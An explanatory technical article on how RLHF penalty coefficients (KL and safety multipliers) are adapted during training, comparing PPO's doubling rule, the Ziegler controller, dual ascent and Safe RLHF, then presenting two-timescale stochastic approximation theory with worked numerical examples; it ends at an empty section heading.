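# Adaptive penalty coefficients in preference fine-tuning and two-timescale convergence theory

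## Rewards, penalties and value estimates in preference fine-tuning

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage of language model training in which developers use people's judgments about competing answers to change how the model responds. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes answers, a second model scores them, and an optimizer makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because the score is an imperfect measure of what people want, developers subtract penalties from it, usually one for drifting away from the starting model and sometimes another for unsafe output. Each penalty has a weight, called the penalty coefficient, which stays fixed in the simplest setups. Adaptive methods change it during training, typically to keep the drift or harm near a chosen level.

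An adaptive penalty coefficient changes the training objective during training. This complicates training the critic, a network that learns to predict how much more reward a partly written answer will collect, because its prediction target changes too. Two-timescale convergence theory gives conditions under which coupled learning processes that run at different speeds converge. Applying it here requires some setup from reinforcement learning.

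### From comparisons to a penalized reward

Human judgments enter through the reward model, a network that maps a prompt x and a response y to a number r(x, y). Developers train it on comparisons in which a labeler picks one of two responses to the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) sets out the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, under which the labeler picks y₁ over y₂ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If the reward for y₁ is one point higher, the labeler has a 73% chance of picking it. The probability depends only on the difference in rewards, so the comparisons determine the reward only up to an additive constant for each prompt.

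The language model in training is the policy, π(y | x), a probability for every response to every prompt. The reference policy, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model from which fine-tuning starts. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained the policy on this modified reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

The log ratio is one nat when a response is e times (about 2.7 times) as likely under the policy as under the reference policy. Its average over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence of π from π_ref, so β is the number of reward points subtracted per nat of divergence. This average is never negative, although the log ratio of a single response can be.

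Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep some randomness in the output and to stop the policy from moving into regions where the reward model is no longer valid. In their tasks of continuing a text in a given style, labelers judged only the style, so the penalty also had to keep the text coherent. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that over-optimized models produce repeated text, sudden changes of language, and reasoning that is easy to follow but badly wrong. According to Lambert, a KL penalty against a reference policy is still the most popular remedy in 2026.

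A language model generates one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The log ratio of a whole response is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens, so the penalty can be applied to each token separately. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe the standard arrangement in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*. Every token receives −β times its own log ratio, and the last token also receives the reward model's score for the complete response. Training code computes these token rewards once, when the policy generates the response, using the value of β at that moment, and reuses them for every update on that batch.

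### Value estimates on a three-token response

A policy-gradient method adjusts the policy's weights θ so that better-than-usual tokens become more likely. For each token y_t in a sampled response it computes the direction in weight space that raises the token's log-probability, multiplies it by a number A_t, and averages:

change in θ ∝ average of A_t ∇ log π(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1))

A positive A_t makes the token y_t more likely, and a negative A_t makes it less likely. Let s_t be the prompt together with the tokens before y_t, and let the value function V(s_t) be the average total reward still to come if the current policy finishes the response from s_t. The right choice for A_t is the advantage, which is the average total reward still to come once the policy has chosen y_t, minus V(s_t). V can't be computed exactly because that would require averaging over every possible ending, so the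 critic, V̂, is a learned estimate of it.

For example, a policy might answer a question about a museum's opening days with "Closed on Mondays", treated here as three tokens. The reward model's score is 1.0 and β is 0.1. The first token has a log ratio of 2.0, so the policy now gives it about 7.4 times its reference probability, and its penalty is 0.20. The third token is slightly less likely than under the reference policy, so it receives a small bonus. The rewards for the three tokens sum to 0.75.

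With the critic's predictions in hand, each step yields a temporal-difference error:

δ_t = r_t + V̂(s_(t+1)) − V̂(s_t)

Here r_t is the token's own reward, and V̂ is zero once the response has ended. This is bootstrapping: the critic's prediction for the next state stands in for the rewards that actually followed. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, proposed a sliding scale between trusting the critic and trusting the observed rewards. Their estimator, GAE, works backward from the end of the response:

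A_t = δ_t + τ A_(t+1)

The recursion starts from zero after the last token, and τ lies between 0 and 1. (Most papers write λ for this parameter, a letter that the safety multiplier needs below. They also include a discount factor for later rewards, which language-model training usually sets to 1.)

| Token | Log ratio (nats) | Reward r_t | Critic's value before the token | δ_t, also the advantage at τ = 0 | Advantage at τ = 0.95 | Advantage at τ = 1 |
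|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 2.0 | −0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| on | 1.0 | −0.10 | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Mondays | −0.5 | 1.05 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The sign of the second token's advantage depends on τ. At τ = 0 the advantage is −0.20, because the token received a penalty of 0.10 and the critic's prediction then dropped from 0.80 to 0.70. At τ = 1 it is +0.15, because the rewards from that point on totaled 0.95 and the critic had predicted 0.80. Training on the same data therefore makes the token less likely at τ = 0 and more likely at τ = 1. The τ = 0 estimate is better if the critic's 0.70 is accurate, since the response then scored above expectation only by chance. If 0.70 is too low, the critic's error has made the τ = 0 estimate wrong.

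An error in V̂(s_t), the prediction made before the token, does not bias the update, because that prediction is the same whichever token comes next. The probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one, so the gradients of their logarithms average to zero, and they still do when multiplied by a constant. An error in V̂(s_(t+1)) can bias the update, because that prediction depends on which token the policy chose, so the error can favor some tokens over others. At τ = 1 the later predictions cancel out of the sum, and V̂(s_t) is the only prediction left. This is why Schulman and colleagues found that τ = 1 gives an unbiased estimate however inaccurate the critic is, while a τ below 1 adds bias only when the critic is inaccurate. However, estimates at τ = 1 are noisier, because each one relies on a single sampled ending.

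In practice τ is usually set near the top of its range. The sample configuration in NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of PPO in NeMo RL*, a guide to a current training library, sets it to 0.95 and uses a separate value of 1 for training the critic. The critic learns by regression, which adjusts its weights to reduce the squared difference between V̂(s_t) and a target equal to the estimated advantage plus the old prediction. For the first state in the table, the target is about 0.73 at τ = 0.95 and exactly 0.75, the observed total, at τ = 1.

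The policy update usually uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch. It clips the ratio between a token's new probability and its probability when the batch was generated, so that pushing the ratio outside a band such as 0.8 to 1.2 does not improve the objective. Because this ratio compares the new policy with the one that generated the batch, clipping limits how quickly the policy changes. The KL penalty limits how far it drifts from the frozen reference policy.

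### What the penalized reward is asking for

For a fixed β, the policy that maximizes the average penalized reward has a known formula, which Rafailov and colleagues state as

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. The derivation is short. Substituting the formula into the objective and rearranging gives, for each prompt,

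E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

where E denotes an average over the policy's responses. The first term on the right does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*.

In a simple example, a prompt has two possible responses. The reference policy gives the cautious one probability 0.9 and the fuller one 0.1, and the reward model scores the fuller one a point higher. With β = 10, the best policy chooses the fuller response 10.9% of the time, barely more often than the reference policy does. With β = 1 it does so 23% of the time, and with β = 0.1, 99.96%. Lowering β therefore moves the policy away from the reference policy and makes it depend more on the reward model's scores, including any errors in them.

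For any given coefficient, the formula gives the policy that training would reach if the policy were perfectly flexible. Training is still needed because the formula depends on Z(x), a sum over every response the model could write, and Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating this sum takes a lot of computation.

### Limits and their prices

Picking the coefficient by hand is hard. In the PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues described the same difficulty with a related penalty on the distance between successive policies, where a value that suits one problem may not suit another, or even a later stage of the same run. It is often easier to choose an acceptable level of drift or harm and derive the weight from that.

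Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, did this for harm. Besides the reward model they trained a cost model, C(x, y), whose output is positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones. They would have liked every response to have a cost of at most zero. Since reinforcement learning cannot easily deliver that, they limited the average cost instead. This is a real weakening, because very safe responses can then offset harmful ones. With the drift penalty included, the problem is to

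maximize E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) subject to E[C] ≤ d

where d is the limit. The standard way to handle such a constraint is to move it into the objective with a weight of its own, λ ≥ 0, the multiplier. The result is the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ (E[C] − d)

For a fixed λ, this is the earlier problem with r − λC in place of r. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) show in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* that the best policy is therefore proportional to π_ref exp((r − λC)/β). They call λ a shadow price for harmfulness, using the economics term for how much the best achievable objective would improve, per unit, if a binding limit were loosened slightly.

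Suppose that in the two-response example the fuller response has a cost of 1 and the cautious one a cost of 0, and keep β = 1. Without a multiplier, the average cost is 0.23. If the limit is 0.30, the policy already meets it and the right multiplier is λ = 0. If the limit is 0.15, the policy must choose the fuller response only 15% of the time, which requires λ ≈ 0.54. If the limit is zero, no finite λ is enough, because the formula always gives the fuller response some probability. Theorems in this area exclude this last case by assuming Slater's condition, which requires that some policy have an average cost strictly below the limit.

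Chittepu and colleagues also calculate how strongly the best policy responds to the penalty coefficient λ. As λ rises, the average cost under that policy falls at a rate equal to the variance of the cost divided by β (with several prompts, the variance within each prompt, averaged over them). A weak drift penalty (small β) therefore makes the best policy more sensitive to a given change in λ, as long as the costs still vary.

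A limit on drift from the reference policy works the same way. To maximize E[r] subject to KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ k, one forms E[r] − β (KL(π ‖ π_ref) − k), where the usual KL coefficient β is the multiplier. Tuning β to reach a chosen KL divergence and tuning λ to reach a chosen cost are therefore both ways of finding a Lagrange multiplier.

The solution of the constrained problem is a saddle point of the Lagrangian, a pair (π*, λ*) at which no change of policy raises L and no change of multiplier lowers it. To lower L, the multiplier λ must increase when the average cost exceeds the limit and decrease toward zero when the cost is below the limit. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, point out that the problem is concave in π and linear in λ only if π can be any probability distribution. The objective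 is not concave in the weights of a neural network, and practical methods alternate small, approximate updates of the policy and the multiplier.

### Three learners with moving targets

Such a method updates the critic, the policy and the coefficient at the same time. If β doubles to 0.2 for the museum response, the token rewards become −0.40, −0.20 and 1.10, and their sum falls from 0.75 to 0.50. The text and the reward model's score stay the same, but a critic that had learned to predict penalized rewards at the old β now predicts the wrong value. The critic's target also changes whenever the policy does, because V is an average over the endings that the current policy would write.

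The optimal policy is proportional to π_ref exp((r − λC)/β), so it changes whenever either coefficient does. The policy is updated toward this optimum using advantages that, for any τ below 1, depend on the critic's predictions of later states. Li and colleagues describe policies trained this way as optimizing "a non-stationary objective". The coefficient is adjusted according to the drift or cost of the current policy, which may still be some distance from the optimum for the current coefficient. How much this circular dependence matters depends on how quickly the policy, critic and coefficient change relative to one another. The critic could lag only slightly or enough to bias the policy's updates, and the policy and coefficient could settle at the saddle point or keep circling it.

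## Rules that change the penalty coefficient during training

The usual rules for updating the penalty coefficient raise it when a quantity measured after each batch, such as the KL divergence or the average cost, is above a target. They differ in which quantity they use and in how far a single update can move the coefficient.

### PPO's doubling rule

The 2017 PPO paper is best known for clipping, but Schulman and colleagues also described an alternative that penalizes each policy update for its size. It maximizes the average of

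(new probability / old probability) × A_t − β KL(π_old ‖ π)

where π_old is the policy that generated the batch. After the gradient steps on a batch, the algorithm measures D, the average KL divergence between π_old and the new policy, and compares it with a target:

- If D is below the target divided by 1.5, β halves.
- If D is above the target times 1.5, β doubles.

Between these two values β stays the same. The new β applies to the next batch.

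This KL divergence compares the policy with its immediate predecessor, not with the reference policy. Schulman and colleagues tried targets from 0.003 to 0.03 nats, which make sense only for a single update. A policy can meet such a target at every update and still be far from the reference policy after thousands of them. The penalty is also part of the policy's objective, not the token rewards, so the critic doesn't have to predict it and doubling this β doesn't change the critic's target.

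The rule can change β quickly, by a factor of 1,024 after ten updates in the same direction. In tests on simulated robots, Schulman and colleagues found that the starting value of β hardly mattered because the rule adjusted it quickly, and that D was only occasionally far from its target. They chose the constants 1.5 and 2 by rule of thumb, and the algorithm was not very sensitive to them. Clipping scored higher in these tests and became the standard form of PPO.

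### A controller for drift from the reference policy

Ziegler and colleagues had a different problem. Language models that they trained with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences from the reference policy, which made the runs hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose the divergence and let β vary. After each batch, their controller computes

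error = clip((KL(π ‖ π_ref) − k) / k, −0.2, 0.2)

β ← β (1 + 0.1 × error)

where k is the target divergence and "clip" replaces any value outside the range with the nearest end of it. The error is relative, so with a target of 6 nats a divergence of 6.6 gives an error of 0.1 and raises β by 1%. A divergence of 7.2 gives an error of 0.2 and raises β by 2%. Anything higher also raises it by 2%, which is the most that β can move in one batch.

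At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy, so the divergence is zero and the controller lowers β by 2% per batch. With a target of 6 nats, it keeps lowering β at that rate until the divergence reaches 4.8 nats. If this takes 50 batches, an initial β of 0.15 falls to about 0.055.

With a limit of 2% per batch, β changes more slowly than under PPO's doubling rule, but it can still change quickly relative to the length of a run. In their text-continuation tasks, Ziegler and colleagues trained on two million responses in batches of 1,024, or about 1,950 batches, with four gradient steps on each. At this maximum rate, β doubles in 35 batches, less than 2% of such a run.

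### What counts as a step

The code that OpenAI released with the paper has a slightly different formula. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a guide whose writers reproduced the original learning curves on the text-continuation tasks, gives it as

β ← β (1 + error × n_steps / horizon)

with the same clipped error, a starting β of 0.15, a target of 6 nats and a horizon of 10,000. Ziegler and colleagues had scaled the reward to have a standard deviation of 1 on the starting model's responses. At the target, the initial penalty therefore averages 0.15 × 6 = 0.9 standard deviations of reward. The guide describes the divergence as the one between the current policy and the previous policy, but that is the quantity in PPO's doubling rule. The formula in the paper uses the reference policy.

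The controller's code does not define n_steps. In a copy of the code posted on Hugging Face, an old trainer from TRL, Hugging Face's library for reinforcement learning on language models, sets it to the number of responses in the batch, counted across all processors. This fits the paper, since a batch of 1,024 divided by a horizon of 10,000 gives 0.102, close to the published gain of 0.1. The summarization runs used batches of 512, for which a gain of 0.1 would require a horizon of about 5,000. On this reading, the horizon is measured in responses, and with a horizon of 10,000, β can double in about 35,000 responses, whatever the batch size.

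The speed per batch does depend on the batch size, and on the library:

- Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the documentation for TRL version 0.11.4, lists the same target and horizon with a default batch of 128. β then changes by at most 0.26% per batch, an eighth of the rate in the paper.
- RL4LMs, another training library, has a fixed gain of 0.1, so β can change by 2% per batch at any batch size.
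- PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.data.llm.utils* sets n_steps to the number of stored KL measurements, and it stores one per batch of responses. With a horizon of 10,000 and an update after every batch, β changes by at most 0.002%, and doubling it takes almost 35,000 batches.

A horizon copied from one library can therefore make the controller a thousand times slower in another. OpenDILab's *Source code for lightrft.trainer.kl_controller* describes n_steps only as "Number of training steps taken", so a developer might supply 1 per batch and get the slower controller. Copying the target can also cause problems, because TRL sums the log ratios over each response before averaging, while the PyTorch code averages over tokens as well. In the PyTorch code, a target of 6 would mean 6 nats per token, which is far more drift than any coherent policy is likely to show, so β would only fall.

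TRL's trainer adjusts β after it updates the policy and the critic, but it uses the KL divergence of the policy that generated the batch, so the new β lags the policy by one round of updates.

### Dual ascent on a multiplier

The standard way to find a Lagrange multiplier step by step is dual ascent. For a limit d on the average cost, it updates the multiplier by

λ ← max(0, λ + c (E[C] − d))

where c is the step size. To see where this comes from, let g(λ) be the highest value of the Lagrangian that any policy can reach at a given λ. The right multiplier is the one that makes g smallest. The slope of g is −(E[C] − d), where E[C] is the average cost under the best policy for that λ, and moving λ against the slope gives the update. (The name "ascent" comes from writing the problem with the opposite sign, as Dai and colleagues do, so that the policy minimizes and the multiplier maximizes.)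 The maximum with zero is necessary because a negative multiplier would reward harm.

In the earlier example of the cautious and the fuller response, with a cost limit of 0.15 and c = 1, the first update raises λ from zero to 0.08. If the policy reaches its new optimum after every update, λ continues to rise toward the required 0.54.

Training code measures the cost of the current policy, not the best one, so the slope is accurate only if the policy has had time to adapt before λ changes again. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the manual of a library for safe reinforcement learning, accordingly describes "a slow update of the penalty factor" alongside the policy updates.

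The multiplier then has to enter the policy update. Safe Policy Optimization's *Lagrangian Methods*, from a similar library, estimates one advantage for the reward and another for the cost, and combines them as

A = (A_reward − λ A_cost) / (1 + λ)

Without the division, a large multiplier would also make every policy update larger.

### Safe RLHF's logarithmic rule

Dai and colleagues used a variant that updates the logarithm of the multiplier:

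ln λ ← ln λ + α λ J_C

Here J_C is the average cost minus the limit, and α is a step size. The factor λ on the right comes from the chain rule, because the derivative of λ J_C with respect to ln λ is λ J_C. Since ln λ can take any real value, the update doesn't need to take a maximum with zero to keep λ positive. Dai and colleagues estimated J_C with a moving average of the cost model's outputs. Averaging reduces the noise between batches but delays the response to a real change in the policy.

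Training ran in three rounds, with α = 0.01 in the first and 0.04 in the other two. With α = 0.04, λ = 1 and an average cost one point above the limit (J_C = 1), ln λ rises by 0.04, which raises λ by about 4%. The same excess cost raises λ by 2% if λ is 0.5 and by 8% if λ is 2. The absolute change is roughly α λ² J_C, so λ changes faster when it is large. If J_C stayed at 1, a multiplier starting at 1 would double in 13 updates, pass 5 after 21 and pass 100 after 27. Decreases slow down as λ shrinks. If J_C stayed at −1, λ would take about 25 updates to fall from 1 to 0.5 and about 225 to reach 0.1.

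The cost should fall long before λ reaches 100, but nothing in the formula caps λ, so it can keep growing if the policy responds slowly or cannot meet the limit. Dai and colleagues set the limit at 0 in the first round and at −3 in the next two. The −3 limit is demanding because the average response must be well on the harmless side of the cost model's scale. A run script for the same method, posted on Hugging Face, caps λ at 5 and averages the cost over a window of 128 responses.

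The KL coefficient in Safe RLHF is nominally fixed at β = 0.1, but its effective weight changes with λ. Dai and colleagues split the KL penalty evenly. They subtracted half of it from the reward and added the other half to the cost, and they also divided the combined objective by 1 + λ. Writing ℓ for the log ratio between the policy and the reference policy, the combination is

[(r − (β/2) ℓ) − λ (C + (β/2) ℓ)] / (1 + λ) = (r − λC) / (1 + λ) − (β/2) ℓ

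The penalty term on the right does not contain λ, but the reward term shrinks as λ grows. Relative to the reward, the KL coefficient is therefore (β/2)(1 + λ), which is 0.05 at λ = 0, 0.1 at λ = 1 and 0.3 at λ = 5. Raising the safety multiplier in this method also pulls the policy closer to the reference policy.

### The KL controller as a form of dual ascent

Applied to β, the multiplier for a drift limit k, dual ascent becomes

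β ← max(0, β + c (KL − k))

As long as the relative error is within ±0.2, the controller of Ziegler and colleagues can be rewritten as

β ← β + (0.1 β / k) (KL − k)

This is dual ascent with a step size of c = 0.1 β/k. At β = 0.15 and k = 6, c is 0.0025 per nat. Under either rule, a positive β stays constant only if the KL divergence equals the target. In the two-response example with a target of 1 nat, both rules settle at β ≈ 0.33, and the policy then gives the fuller response 69% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues called their rule a proportional controller, but each update adds to ln β, so the coefficient depends on the sum of past errors. This is why the KL divergence can settle exactly on the target.

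Dual ascent takes a bigger step when the divergence is further from its target, but the controller clips its step, so it changes β by the same 2% whether the divergence is 7.2 nats or 12. Clipping limits how far a single noisy batch can move β, but it also limits the response to a real, sudden jump in divergence.

Dual ascent and the controller also differ when the limit is slack, meaning that the policy would satisfy it even without a penalty. In the two-response example, a policy trained with β = 0 ends up choosing the fuller response every time, at a KL divergence of ln 10, or 2.3 nats, so it can't reach a target of 6 nats. Dual ascent lowers β to exactly zero and leaves it there, while the controller keeps multiplying β by 0.98 after every batch. A tiny β has almost no effect, so this difference matters only if the limit later starts to bind, for example because the prompts change. If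 β has shrunk by a factor of 100, the controller needs about 230 batches at full speed to restore it, whereas dual ascent raises β from zero in steps of the usual size. Safe RLHF's rule has this weakness to a greater degree, because its steps shrink with the square of λ.

Making the step depend on β also has an advantage. If a developer multiplies all reward scores by ten, the β needed to hold the policy at a given divergence becomes ten times larger. The controller changes β by a percentage at each step, so it approaches the new value at the same relative speed. Dual ascent with a fixed c becomes ten times slower, so the developer has to retune c for each reward model.

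| Rule | What it measures | Change in the coefficient per update | Where it rests |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO's doubling rule | KL from the previous policy | Halves, doubles or stays the same | Anywhere within a factor of 1.5 of the target |
| Controller of Ziegler and colleagues | KL from the reference policy | 0.1 β (KL − k)/k, at most 2% of β | KL = k |
| Dual ascent | Cost or KL minus its limit | Step size c times the excess | At the limit, or at zero if the limit is slack |
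| Safe RLHF | Moving average of the cost minus its limit | About α λ² J_C | At the limit |

### Adaptive coefficients in 2025 and 2026

TRL version 0.11.4 used an adaptive KL coefficient by default, with a starting β of 0.2. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* that the developers deleted the adaptive controller when they rewrote the library, and that practitioners have since returned to a small fixed β or, in many recipes for reasoning models, to no KL penalty.

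The choice between a fixed penalty and none depends largely on where the reward comes from. Many recent recipes use verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the response, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution. Lambert argues that such rewards are much less prone to over-optimization than a learned reward model, so the penalty has less to prevent. Recipes for agents that use tools over many turns have gone furthest in removing the penalty. According to Lambert, GLM-5's recipe omits it to speed up improvement, and Moonshot's recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 have neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy. Lambert and colleagues set β to zero in TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, after finding that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward. Open-instruct, an open training codebase, has a fixed β of 0.05.

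These examples come from one practitioner's lecture, not a count of published recipes, but current software is consistent with them because it makes the adaptive controller optional. nano-verl's *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)* documents a "fixed" and an "adaptive" setting, with a default coefficient of 0.001, far below the 0.15 of 2019. OpenDILab's trainer creates an adaptive controller only if the user specifies a KL target, and otherwise keeps β constant.

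In agent training, concern has shifted to drift between the policy being trained and the one that wrote the responses. Long interactions, delayed updates and small numerical differences between the generation and training software can all cause it. Lambert describes this drift as the main cause of failure in such runs. It is close to what PPO's doubling rule measured in 2017, but the new methods ignore the gradient from tokens whose probabilities under the two policies differ too much, and they have no penalty coefficient to adapt. Researchers are still studying adaptive multipliers for safety constraints, including Li and colleagues in their 2026 work on last-iterate convergence.

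## Stochastic approximation at two speeds

The rules for β and λ repeatedly add a small correction to the current value, in a direction estimated from noisy data. Training updates the critic and the policy in the same way. Stochastic approximation is the theory of such recursions, and two-timescale convergence theory is its branch for coupled recursions.

### One noisy recursion

In 1951 Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro studied how to solve an equation f(x) = 0 when one can measure f(x) only with noise. Their method repeats

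x_(n+1) = x_n + a_n (f(x_n) + noise)

where a_n is the step size of update n. For a well-behaved f, it converges to the solution if the steps satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions:

a_1 + a_2 + a_3 + … = ∞ and a_1² + a_2² + a_3² + … < ∞

Because the step sizes have an infinite sum, x can move any distance to reach the solution. Suppose that f(x) = −x, so the solution is zero, and that x starts at 1 with no noise. Steps of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on multiply x by 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on. The product of all these factors is 1/2, so x never falls below 1/2, however long the recursion runs. With steps of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, whose sum is infinite, x shrinks to zero.

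Each update adds noise with variance proportional to a_n². Because the sum of these squares is finite, the total variance of the remaining noise shrinks to zero as n grows. With a constant step a, the noise persists. In the same example, if the noise has variance σ², the variance of x settles at aσ²/(2 − a), or about aσ²/2 for a small step.

Steps proportional to n^(−ν) meet both conditions when ν is above 1/2 and at most 1. With a_n = 1/n, the update x ← x + (C_n − x)/n gives the average of the costs C_n measured so far.

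### The two-timescale theorem

Borkar (1997), in *Stochastic approximation with two time scales*, analyzed a pair of coupled recursions:

x_(n+1) = x_n + a_n (f(x_n, y_n) + noise)

y_(n+1) = y_n + b_n (g(x_n, y_n) + noise)

Here x is the fast variable and y the slow one. In reinforcement learning, x could be the critic's weights and y the policy's. Borkar (2024), in *Stochastic Approximation with Two Time Scales*, restates the theorem with these premises:

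1. Both step sizes satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions, and the ratio b_n/a_n tends to zero.
2. The functions f and g are Lipschitz, which means that a change in x or y changes their values by at most a fixed multiple of that change.
3. The noise averages to zero given everything that has happened so far, and its variance is at most a constant times 1 + |x|² + |y|².
4. The values x_n and y_n stay bounded.
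5. At any fixed y, the differential equation dx/dt = f(x, y) has a unique stable resting point h(y), and h is Lipschitz.
6. The differential equation dy/dt = g(h(y), y), which describes y when x is always at its resting point, has a unique resting point y* that it reaches from any start.

Then, with probability one, y_n converges to y* and x_n converges to h(y*).

A typical choice is a_n = n^(−0.6) and b_n = 1/n. The slow step is then about 6% of the fast one after 1,000 updates and 0.4% after a million.

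### The proof through differential equations

The update x_(n+1) = x_n + a_n f(x_n, y_n) is also Euler's method for solving dx/dt = f(x, y) numerically, with time step a_n. This lets us replace each noisy recursion with a differential equation in the proof.

The first part of the proof measures time as the running sum of the fast step sizes a_n. Over any interval of fixed length T, the accumulated noise tends to zero because the squared step sizes have a finite sum. Meanwhile, y moves by at most T times the largest ratio b_n/a_n in the interval times a bound on g, which also tends to zero. Since y is nearly constant on this timescale, x follows dx/dt = f(x, y) with y fixed and approaches h(y).

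The proof then measures time by adding up the slow steps b_n. As the ratio of slow to fast step sizes shrinks, a fixed stretch of slow time contains more and more fast time, so x is already close to h(y). The slow variable y therefore follows dy/dt = g(h(y), y), which converges to y*.

Borkar and Pattathil (2018), in *Concentration bounds for two time scale stochastic approximation*, compare the scheme to a nested loop that updates x until it nearly converges before each update of y. For a critic and a policy, this would mean retraining the critic almost completely after every policy update. The two-timescale method updates both at once and gets the same long-run result by keeping the slower variable's steps small. The same argument extends to three speeds, with the penalty coefficient as the slowest variable.

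### What fails without each premise

The speed ratio matters even in simple systems. Suppose the fast variable x moves in the direction f = y − x, while the slow variable y moves in the direction g = 2y − 3x. At any fixed y, x settles at h(y) = y. Substituting this into g gives −y, so y converges to zero under the slow equation, and every premise about resting points holds. At equal step sizes, however, x lags too far behind y to stabilize it, and both spiral outward. The system is stable only if the slow step is less than half the fast one.

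Vidyasagar (2026), in *Convergence of Two Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, uses actor–critic methods, which train a policy and a critic together, as an example of equations that are unstable when both variables move at the same speed but stable when the speeds differ enough. Vidyasagar also derives an explicit limit on the ratio of the slow speed to the fast one, below which the coupled equations are stable. The limit is higher when each variable settles quickly on its own, and lower when the two influence each other strongly. A ratio that tends to zero eventually falls below the limit, even if the limit is unknown.

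Without the Lipschitz condition, an update can overshoot. Solutions of dx/dt = −x³ approach zero from any starting point, but updates with a step of 0.1 take x from 5 to −7.5, then to 34.7, and then below −4,000. The condition on h also matters because if h jumps at some value of y, a tiny movement of y across that value leaves x far from its new resting point. Fine-tuning without a KL penalty can produce such jumps, because the policy that maximizes r − λC may switch from one response to another as λ crosses a threshold. A KL penalty makes the best policy change smoothly.

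Noise with a persistent bias moves the resting point. If the noise in the update of x averages 0.1 instead of zero, a variable that should settle at y settles at y + 0.1, and longer training doesn't remove the offset. Vidyasagar's theorem allows biased noise only if the bias shrinks fast enough for the sum of step size times bias to be finite.

Boundedness is an awkward premise because it concerns the recursion's behavior, which is what the theorem is meant to establish. Borkar notes that it usually needs a separate proof. Several routes exist:

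- Borkar and Meyn (2000), in *The O.D.E. Method for Convergence of Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning*, derived boundedness from the stability of a related differential equation, which describes how f behaves very far from the origin. Vidyasagar points out that this test can never succeed if f grows more slowly than x.
- Vidyasagar proves boundedness directly, using a function that measures the distance from rest and shrinks on average. This requires both variables to return to rest exponentially fast.
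- *Non-Expansive Mappings in Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (2025) has a weaker stability condition on the slow variable but requires b_n² ≤ a_n³, a stronger separation of speeds.

An engineer can also keep the variables bounded by clipping them to a fixed range, as the Safe RLHF run script does when it caps λ at 5.

If the fast equation has several resting points, as gradient descent on a non-convex loss can, h(y) is no longer a single value. Borkar's 2024 paper shows that the slow variable still follows an average of g over the long-run behavior of x, but there may be several such averages for the same y. The theory then confines y to a set of possible paths without predicting which one it takes, and Borkar describes choosing among them as an open challenge.

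Finally, y may never settle even when x tracks h(y) perfectly. For example, two slow variables that follow dy₁/dt = −y₂ and dy₂/dt = y₁ circle the origin forever. Separating the speeds removes the delay between x and y, but it can't make y converge when the slow equation itself doesn't.

### A fast variable that follows a moving target

The theorem says where the variables end up, but a training run stops after a finite number of updates. What matters then is the tracking error, the distance between x and h(y). A scalar example is enough to compute it. Let x follow y with a constant step,

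x_(n+1) = x_n + a (y_n − x_n)

and let y increase by a fixed amount v at every update. The gap e_n = y_n − x_n then obeys

e_(n+1) = (1 − a) e_n + v

Each update closes a fraction a of the gap, and the target's movement adds v, so the gap settles where these balance, at e = v/a. With a = 0.1 and v = 0.01, the gap grows from zero to 0.065 after 10 updates and 0.099 after 44, approaching 0.1. Since y moves by b × g per update, the settled gap equals (b/a) × g, so halving the slow step size b halves the gap.

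This gap is a bias, because x is always behind y. Averaging over more data at each update would not reduce the gap.

The result changes if the target comes to rest. Suppose y shrinks toward zero according to y_(n+1) = (1 − b) y_n, with b smaller than a. The gap then settles at b/(a − b) times y's distance from zero. When a = 0.1 and b = 0.01, this ratio is 1/9, so x is about 11% farther from zero than y. Both still converge to zero, so the lag in this example changes the path x takes but not its limit.

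Now suppose again that y moves at the constant speed v, and that x follows noisy measurements of y with variance σ². The mean squared tracking error is approximately

aσ²/2 + (v/a)²

A larger fast step a reduces the lag but adds noise. With σ = 1 and v = 0.01, the best a is about 0.07. Raising it to 0.5 would make the error about six times larger, although x would follow y more closely on average. In general, the best a is proportional to v^(2/3), and therefore to b^(2/3) if v is proportional to b.

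A target that moves at random is much easier to follow than one that moves steadily. If each update of y adds independent noise of standard deviation b, the squared gap is about b²/(2a), because successive movements partly cancel. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.01, this is 0.0005. Steady movement of b per update would give b²/a² = 0.01, 20 times as large.

### Rates with shrinking steps

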